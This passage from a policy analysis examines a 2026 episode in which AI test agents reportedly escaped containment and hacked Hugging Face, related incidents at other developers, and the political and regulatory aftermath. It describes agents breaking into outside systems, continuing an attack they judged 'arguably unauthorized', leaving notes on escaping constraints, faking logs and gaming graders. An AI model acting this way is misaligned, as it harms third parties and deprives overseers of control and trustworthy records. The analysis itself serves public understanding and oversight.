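On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had also used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, though without compromising them. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

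More incidents involving Anthropic's models emerged in October. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that one model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. The department had processed none of them. Nineteen were submitted in August, after Anthropic had published the lessons of its first review. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), found that Anthropic's agents had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the company had since changed how it tests models.

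| Made public | Developer | Who was affected | When it happened | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Meta | One company | Not given | Not given |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies | May | Not given |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Australian Medicare statistics site | June | OpenAI |
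| 25 September | OpenAI | US government websites | Not given | OpenAI and Transluce |
| 9 October | Anthropic | State Department, Philadelphia police | May and August | Not given |

Several of these incidents happened before the Hugging Face attack, so the apparent wave was partly due to the disclosure of earlier incidents. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases of July to September also had the same cause, in Irregular's tests, so they are closer to one accident than to three independent ones. The Medicare breach is better evidence that the behaviour was widespread, because the agent had an ordinary research task.

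### Opposite lessons from the same facts

Some security experts had told reporters before the attack that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make governments act (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). The comparison was apt, because people who accepted the same facts about the attack drew different conclusions from them.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an essay for Lawfare, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) describes three reactions to the attack. Some people admired the models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" Others felt the attack had confirmed their fears. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, renewed his call for an international ban on developing it. The rest blamed OpenAI for building a bad test environment.

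When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked much of the work, because records of an attack look like preparations for one. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an "open-weight" Chinese model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Delangue told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Scott Alexander, who collected reactions in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, points out that Hugging Face makes its living from open models and so had an interest in promoting this account. He also writes that GLM-5.2 analysed the records after the attack, rather than fighting it off, and failed to identify the culprit.

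Alexander also disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks is reassured by how little damage the attack did. He compares this to concluding from the first light rain that a hurricane is harmless. The comparison depends on knowing that hurricanes get stronger towards the centre, and Alexander thinks the steady improvement of AI since 2017 justifies a similar expectation. The Center for AI Safety makes much the same point in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, that the damage was limited but the abilities behind it could do far more. A reader who doubts that AI will keep improving steadily could accept the same facts about the attack and still agree with Cowen.

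### The dismissals and Newton's replies

Other people thought there was nothing to learn. The journalist Casey Newton posted on the social network Bluesky about a further discovery at OpenAI, where, according to Reuters, one agent had left notes telling future versions of itself how to escape the company's constraints. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton sorts the hostile replies into a few types. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

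One response was that the attack was a marketing stunt by OpenAI, which needs investors. Newton calls this ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved. The two companies' accounts are even stronger evidence against the claim. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI said anything, and described an intruder spreading through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI's timeline puts the same stage of the attack on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday. Because the accounts match, the attack is very unlikely to have been invented.

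The later disclosures also count against the marketing theory. If breaking into a real company were good publicity, Google would hardly have kept quiet about three break-ins for seven weeks, and OpenAI would not have reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for tip-offs. Anthropic stressed that its models had used basic techniques. Alexander adds that OpenAI paused training after the attack, which costs money. He says he will admit he was wrong if the company needed to pause anyway to rearrange its computers.

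Newton takes more seriously the idea that OpenAI might benefit from describing a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but he doubts that the benefit outweighs the risk. Kahn and Forlini likewise call the admission alarming but also "a subtle brag". This milder accusation is about how OpenAI described the incident, so matching logs cannot refute it.

Another reply was that software has no intentions, so the only intent came from the people who wrote the instructions. Newton answers that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. According to Alexander, the test's instructions told the models to solve each problem by "the intended method", and stealing the answers was not that method. OpenAI's August report quotes an agent's reasoning that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", but that agent and others continued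 the attack. Whether any of this amounts to intent is a philosophical question, and the answer doesn't change what Hugging Face has to repair.

The remaining reply was that the models were only acting out the hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. Newton thinks this may be partly true, but he argues that people should worry more if science fiction turns out to be self-fulfilling. OpenAI's report suggests a more ordinary cause, which is that the models had learned to cheat in training and kept looking for ways to cheat because they could not give up. One training run that contributed to the main model rewarded attempts to find hidden files and probe the test system, and these attempts became more common. Testers also gave the models 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each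 other during the attack.

The agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had answers because they believed the grader would check how they had found each one. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort was wasted.

### Ordinary carelessness

Newton was answering strangers on social media, but the more serious criticism came from people who work in security. Klonick quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits calling the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research told Kahn and Forlini that OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated" was "either a cop out or a marketing strategy". He suspected that OpenAI had failed to control its own laboratory, and asked why any business would trust it with sensitive data again.

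Much of what came out later supports them. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents getting onto the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related breakdown in early July did not grasp what that meant. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests. In the cases involving Irregular, the internet connection was on when it should have been off. Anthropic described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. A harness is the software and set-up around a model.

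OpenAI's July repair serves as a test of the carelessness explanation. The company blocked a route that the agents had used, removed the credentials they had found and rebuilt the software. On 8 July, the day the timeline records the rebuild as complete, the agents got back onto the internet by another route. If one careless mistake had caused the problem, the repair should have ended it. The test is imperfect because OpenAI didn't understand what it was fixing.

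In Anthropic's incidents, it is easier to separate human error from the models' behaviour. Irregular's and Anthropic's mistake explains how Claude reached real companies. It doesn't explain why one version carried on after recognising that its target was real while another stopped, since both had the same connection. Carelessness therefore seems to explain most of how the models got out in the Anthropic cases, and how long models went unnoticed at OpenAI, but it explains less of what they did once they were out.

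Part of what looks careless was a deliberate choice by OpenAI to switch off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so that it could measure the most they could do. Beth Barnes of METR, whom Alexander quotes, thinks the company deserves credit for running such tests, since it could have avoided the risk by reporting that its models had no worrying abilities. That is a good reason to run the tests and to contain them more securely.

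People worried about AI can also overstate what the attack shows. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that it did not show that training models to behave well fails, because OpenAI might not have given some of these models that training. He feared that campaigners would claim too much and "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Alexander notes that this was a guess, but Shlegeris was right that the claim went beyond the evidence at the time.

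### Klonick's case against the fixes

Klonick accepts that the attack was real and that OpenAI did not stage it, but she objects to how the company described it. In its statement, OpenAI emphasised that its models were capable and determined enough to get out, and said little about negligence. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. OpenAI then enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models, so the victim became a user of the product that had attacked it. She adds that all this helps a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick cites Vinsel's concept of criti-hype, and she criticises the company selling the technology as much as the critics who believe its claims.

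Klonick worries most about the effect on law. A legislator who believes the story about the too-powerful machine will want an off switch, and the day after OpenAI's statement two members of Congress proposed a bill to require one. Klonick thinks the attack exposed different problems. A company had disabled its safeguards and harmed an outsider, with no outside oversight, no duty to warn anybody and no clear liability. She wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of test environments, security standards for hacking tests and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a bad rule is hard to remove once companies have built their compliance around it, as with cookie notices on websites.

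The timeline supports her point about the off switch. OpenAI could stop its tests whenever it wanted, and it began doing so on 19 July, when it found out what was happening. A better switch would not have shortened the period before that, when nobody was looking.

Klonick's claim that alarm about powerful AI "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses" is weaker. The bill she criticises also requires companies to report safety incidents, which is on her own list of remedies. Helen Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, finds the attack alarming but recommends nearly the same remedies as Klonick. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the attack the first that AI conceived, designed and carried out. She recommends regular testing of the models that companies use internally and, in the longer run, incident reporting and resident examiners like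 those in large banks. Miotti's proposed ban fits Klonick's argument much better than Toner's proposals do.

Klonick also wrote that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", which was a fair guess on 29 July. It describes the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases well, but OpenAI's models had to find unknown flaws to get out. Her remedies have a related gap, because an audit of a company's containment would not reveal that its training had been rewarding models for getting past security barriers.

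### Why this incident drew attention

By early August, the Digital Spirits essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* was questioning why the attack had surprised anyone. It lists earlier incidents that should have alarmed people just as much. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. Between December and February an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public websites without being asked. On 1 July the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker that it believed to be the first to automate a whole attack.

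The essay suggests that the July incidents made a good story and that people with authority said they mattered. Its claim that little was new is only partly right. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, people chose the targets and used AI as a tool, so those cases were misuse rather than misbehaviour. The essay also acknowledges in a footnote that an OpenAI model's discovery of an unknown flaw was new. The table compares the essay's cases on the features that might explain the difference.

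| Case | Outside victim | Victim detected it | AI company admitted its own model acted unprompted | Wide attention that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mythos Preview's escape, 2026 | No | No | Yes, quietly | No |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, prominently | Yes |

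The Hugging Face attack is the only case with every feature, so the table cannot show which of them mattered. Having a victim was not enough to attract the same notice, since Mexico's losses were far larger than Hugging Face's but attracted less.

Detection by the victim seems to have mattered indirectly. The Medicare agency had noticed nothing, and the breach still reached the United Nations. But Hugging Face's announcement meant that OpenAI could not treat the matter as private once it had traced the attack. OpenAI would probably have discovered the escape anyway, since its alert of 19 July came from activity on its own network. Given Google's silence, it is less clear that OpenAI would have told the public. Toner notes that no rule required either company to disclose anything.

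The five days between the two announcements come closest to an experiment on the effect of OpenAI's admission. From 16 July the public knew that an AI system had attacked a well-known victim, but not who was responsible, which was roughly the situation with JadePuffer. The bill in Congress came on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's statement. Politicians can write to OpenAI and summon its executives, which they could not do while the agent was unidentified. Who takes the blame also matters. Anthropic announced the Chinese operation with considerable authority and got front pages, but it was reporting what somebody else had done with its product.

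The other disclosures came later, so repetition cannot explain the first burst of attention, but it probably explains why the subject stayed in the news until October. Anthropic's review shows that the later disclosures were largely a result of the first one. Earlier events may also have prepared officials. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American regulators. The essay's list, however, is a reason not to rely on repetition, since four incidents in nine months had not been enough.

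It also helped that the attack made a good story. A reader commenting under Hugging Face's first announcement called it "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was Terminator 3. A familiar plot lets people understand an event quickly, but it also gives them a reason to laugh at it. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had until recently dismissed such warnings as science fiction.

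### The attack against Birkland's definition

The attack was sudden for the public, who learned of it in two announcements within a week, but less so for the industry. Toner calls it an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected something like this. Altman nevertheless said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and Alexander wonders how somebody who had read the literature on AI risk could be surprised by such a predictable event. OpenAI also had less excuse than most to be surprised, given what one of its teams had seen in May.

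Incidents like the Hugging Face attack were rare in July 2026, but by October disclosures by four companies had made them look much less so. As with Kingdon's air crashes, a second case probably helps draw attention to the problem at first. If break-ins during tests become routine, though, officials will learn less from each new one, and reporters may stop covering them.

The harm was real but small. Hugging Face had to rebuild computers and replace credentials, and the models copied some private data. As after Three Mile Island, most of the alarm was about what might come next, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". Unlike the reactor accident, the attack left another company to repair the damage, and OpenAI did not claim that its safety systems had worked.

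Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, but an awkward one for anybody seeking regulation. Its head thanked OpenAI, and neither company asked for new rules. Unlike the parents who sued over their children's deaths, Hugging Face did not give legislators someone to speak for, but it did give them an argument for open models.

The attack fits Birkland's pattern worst on simultaneous discovery. OpenAI knew of its own role before anybody else, though only by a day, and law enforcement knew of the break-in before the public did. The Medicare breach departed further from the pattern, because Australian officials knew about it for almost two weeks before their prime minister made it public. Their emails show they worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready.

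## What governments, companies and campaigners did after the attack

By early December 2026, several states were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and six large technology companies had made safety promises at the White House. Congress had passed no AI safety law. California had enacted two laws on checking AI systems, but legislators had introduced both bills more than a year before the attack.

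Attention was the easiest outcome to get. Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Leong (2026) posted *What should the EA community be doing now* on an online forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. He wrote that the attack had "blown the Overton Window right open", meaning that people were now willing to discuss ideas they would have dismissed a month earlier. One person replied that this was the first AI development their mother had heard of. Another described Reddit users who would support almost any rule against data centres but accused anyone who believed the reports of falling for AI marketing. Many people had evidently heard of the attack but did not believe the reports.

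Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that members of Congress had been quick to express concern but that neither party had settled on a plan. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

### Investigations under existing laws

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to keep eleven categories of records, including any notes its agents had left for future versions of themselves, and to protect staff who reported wrongdoing.

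The attorneys general built their case from press reports, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's statement, which they quoted repeatedly. OpenAI's admission became evidence against it within two weeks. This supports the view that companies risk more by admitting a fault than by boasting about a product.

They also demanded that OpenAI stop running hacking tests of the kind that led to the attack until it could show that it ran them responsibly. This would protect bystanders, but companies use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it, so a long halt would leave everyone knowing less about the next model's dangers.

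Alabama went further when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, on 20 August. His office announced it four days later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, said in early September that he was investigating the attack, and he sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. Dempsey notes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that Bonta described an investigation of "incidents", in the plural, and said he was watching the whole industry's compliance with Californian law.

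Before the attack, on 12 June, New York's attorney general had already served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, about matters such as its advertising and how it keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). After the attack, state officials had a new subject to raise with the company, and the Republican letter was much angrier in tone.

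Congress did less. According to the Center for AI Safety, many members, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to Altman and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic asking for more information. Casar also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings with the heads of AI companies. On 10 September it emerged that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned an inquiry by a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

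Investigations came quickly because they required no new laws. Attorneys general already had powers over consumer fraud and privacy, much as California's vehicle regulator already had power over Cruise's permits. But those powers also limit what they can ask. A consumer protection case can establish whether OpenAI misled people about its safety, but it is poorly suited to deciding how a company should isolate a test environment.

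### Promises at the White House

On 14 September President Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Fifteen days later he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

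The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it and still has no penalties for missing them. Speaker Johnson had told reporters in September that the companies could "self-police", and the accord lets them do roughly that while the government watches.

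On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to carry out the accord (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies, leads it. He may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

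The task force set its first deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the six companies. By the end of the month, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story also published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

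An auditor the company hires has the same weakness as the outside experts OpenAI engaged after the attack. Even an honest, thorough auditor depends on the company for access and for the next contract. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but the law sets standards for their work and regulators can punish them.

### The demand to report incidents

The Super Intelligence Force took its most forceful step on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The Force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it chose Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to lead the design of a process for companies to report to the government (Hoefer (2026), in *The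 Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force also started a 120-day clock, which runs out in February 2027, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

This demand is hard to classify because "must" implies a legal duty, but no federal statute requires AI companies to report such incidents. A company might still treat the demand as binding, since in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days. Trump also boasted of having "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. But a demand that rests on the government's general ability to make trouble for companies can disappear as soon as officials lose interest, as Project Impact did.

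Immediate disclosure also helps only once a company knows what has happened. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, and the company detected it in late September. The police criticised the delay of about two months. A disclosure deadline that runs from when the company finds out would not have prevented most of that delay.

The day after the Force's first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency, and the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattack. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts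 even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving.

That definition is close to the meaning of AI misbehaviour. It is broader than California's because it would not exclude the Hugging Face attack for causing limited damage or for occurring in a test setting. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one, and they set up channels for reporting control incidents and near misses.

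They ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Such logs would have been useful in July, since METR found that OpenAI's models had faked parts of their logs.

Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, which is exactly the information a prosecutor would want. The federal agencies are asking companies to write such reports while state attorneys general are issuing subpoenas for them. Without some legal protection for honest reports, companies would have good reason to write vaguer ones, and they may do so.

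### What has passed and what has not

No federal AI safety law had passed by early December. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most far-reaching House bill, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act), on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for bigger companies. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has made it unpopular with some safety campaigners and Democrats.

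LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the bill, showed no action by early September except referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Later that month the chairman of Energy and Commerce, the more important committee, said a vote on AI legislation would probably wait until 2027. In December Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still described AI safety bills as waiting for action. Any bills pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

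House committees approved eleven AI bills during the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 16 September, the House passed a bill on the effect of data centres on electricity prices. This is a small piece of evidence that Congress responds more readily to AI's economic effects than to other concerns about AI.

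In the Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed their leaders to allow a vote on a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican. Thune was unsure whether it would make any progress.

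Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent for a "kill switch" that the companies would control themselves. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably in the weeks after them.

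California did more. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess the risks of advanced models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The state has until January 2028 to set up the approval system and until January 2029 to create the register. Neither law includes a kill switch. New York and Illinois had settled the main contents of their laws on advanced AI before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the attack.

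The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, but the AI Act had set that date in 2024. According to the New York Times, the Commission's president gathered senior officials on 4 September to discuss AI. The commissioners have since been considering tougher rules but have not reached a conclusion. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, so it is unclear whether it covers the July attack.

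On 27 September the Times concluded from more than 20 interviews that governments were falling behind. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter about AI, summarised their response as "debating, drafting and waiting" in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). That was a fair description of legislatures, and it still is of Congress. But it undervalues the investigations, which by then included one subpoena from Alabama, and Parekh published it on the day of the accord. In late October, Dempsey wrote that much of the activity might be "churn" but some of it "could have bite".

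Ten weeks after the attack, it is also early to criticise the response as slow. The Oil Pollution Act came more than a year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though drafts of it existed before the spill. People who expect AI to improve very fast will answer that a year is too long to wait.

### Those who tried to widen the issue

AI company employees soon began to widen the issue beyond the security of one company's tests. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems.

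Their employers followed in September. Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out the legislation he wanted, including outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He opposed a general pause. Oil executives, by contrast, did not usually respond to public anger over a spill by asking Congress to give the government power to stop their tankers.

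OpenAI's own appeal came close to using Kingdon's vocabulary. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned and endorsed four Californian bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405. The company emailed congressional offices the same day. It fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur, though unusually it had also caused the problem.

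To explain why the window had opened, Chris Lehane cites the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist. He leaves out the most obvious reason, the July attack, and never mentions Hugging Face. But he does propose that companies give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models break through during development or testing. That rule is plainly a response to the July attack, and also to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded a month earlier and had not yet reported to the Australian government.

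Outside the companies, an unusual political alliance appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September, where Trahan spoke alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders had already asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development.

More than two dozen campaign groups from the left and right had a narrower aim, asking the White House to publish its framework for testing new models. Officials had shown the framework to companies on 4 August but withheld it from everyone else. One nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued for its release. These groups wanted outsiders to see the rules, since an issue is already partly contained when only officials and companies can discuss it.

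### Those who tried to contain or redirect it

The largest industry letter of the summer, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on models that anyone can download. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it on 24 July. It had 25 signatories that day and 77 within a few days. Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a security group of about 35 organisations, on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

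The attack was at most one cause of this letter. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled the best American ones. White House officials accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's model and threatened sanctions, and American firms feared a ban on Chinese models. Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run open models.

But the attack gave the signatories a better argument. They wrote that closed systems can fail in ways that outside reviewers cannot see, and OpenAI's closed models had just done so. Hugging Face, the victim, signed the letter eight days after disclosing the break-in. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had hired to check its account of the attack, also signed, and OpenAI itself joined within a day or so.

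This argument redirects the debate towards wider access as the remedy, without requiring signatories to claim that the attack was trivial. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated banning open models. He proposed testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Lehane later asked that safety rules not become "open-weights policy by another name".

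Trump contained the issue more bluntly. He called the warnings a hoax, and he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, to say the same of Amodei's campaign. He also told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

Republicans responded differently to predictions of AI disaster than to the break-in itself. Trump used the word "hoax" in response to executives who predicted disaster, and predictions are easier to dismiss because they can be wrong or self-serving. The fifteen Republican attorneys general were responding to something that had already happened, and they warned OpenAI that it might have broken the law. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still thought that regulation should begin with the industry.

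David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the more sophisticated accusation, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This is the regulatory version of the criti-hype argument. Amodei's proposed wait would bind whoever is in the lead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders, so it does not look like a plan to hold back everyone else. A government power to block training might still protect established companies from a newcomer that is catching up. Sacks's charge would be stronger with evidence that the plan would burden rivals more than Anthropic.

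### Did the incidents cause the measures?

The kill switch bill shows how misleading dates can be. Its text on Ted Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting stamp of 13 July, the last day of the attack. That was three days before Hugging Face said anything in public and eight days before OpenAI did. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, released the bill the day after OpenAI's statement and formally introduced it on 23 July. A news report on the same website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says they did so "in light of" the company's admission.

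So OpenAI's admission cannot have produced the bill, although it may have determined when the sponsors announced it and what coverage they got. Kate Klonick's example of alarm leading to a bad remedy is also weaker than it seemed, because legislators had wanted an off switch before they heard about the attack.

The bill is a poor fit for the July attack. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", but the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors might argue that the models were no longer in a test once they had reached the internet, but someone drafting a response to the attack would probably have made clear that it was covered.

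The FRONTIER Act is a similar case. Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft on 4 June (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), and according to the Times they began writing it in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The final text is stamped 10:56 on the morning after OpenAI's statement. One of the bill's sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, nevertheless cited the escape "just this week" as the kind of incident that should not stay behind closed doors (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

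A month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was trying to add language on containing AI systems to the bill because of the attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). This implies that the bill did not already address what went wrong.

The table sets out the same comparison for the main measures.

| Measure | Date | What existed before OpenAI's statement of 21 July | Link to the incidents |
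|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Draft dated 13 July | Sponsors linked it to the attack |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | Draft published 4 June | A sponsor cited the attack |
| Letter from 15 states | 3 August | A 42-state inquiry into other matters | The attack is its subject |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 in California | Signed 9 September | Both bills, since early 2025 | OpenAI backed them, citing new capabilities |
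| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz bill | In negotiation, September | A similar bill in the last Congress | Negotiators cited a resignation |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary testing order of 2 June | Followed the incidents and the executives' warnings |
| Demand for immediate disclosure | 9 October | No federal duty to report | Came with Anthropic's disclosure |
| Federal incident guidance | Mid-October | General guidance on cyberattacks | Definition fits the incidents closely |

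Investigations and voluntary guidance owe the most to the incidents. The proposed laws that would bind companies mostly contain what their sponsors already wanted, as Birkland's work on oil spills and September 11 would suggest. Even the plan for an industry standards body has an earlier source. The White House announced a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI on 14 July, and Bloomberg reported on 17 July, four days before OpenAI's statement, that the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the private body that supervises American stockbrokers (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

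The summer's events also had several other possible causes, though an outsider looking only at the dates would probably have credited the visa forms. People involved in the negotiations said the Senate bill that Thune supported owed most to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Mythos had alarmed officials in the spring, Kimi K3 in July and Astra in August. When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, he said that no incident had prompted the decision.

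The incidents may still have affected legislation. A bill can be ready for years before an event changes who is willing to support it. OpenAI said it was now backing some Californian bills that it had not endorsed before, which looks like such a change. But it gave the recent jump in capabilities as its reason, and it announced its support after the legislature had passed the bills.

The attack may also influence what Congress decides not to do. The Uber crash helped stop a bill that would have overridden state rules on self-driving cars, and the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on AI. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. If Congress drops the override clause and the clause's opponents cite the attack, the incidents will have changed federal policy without producing a new rule.

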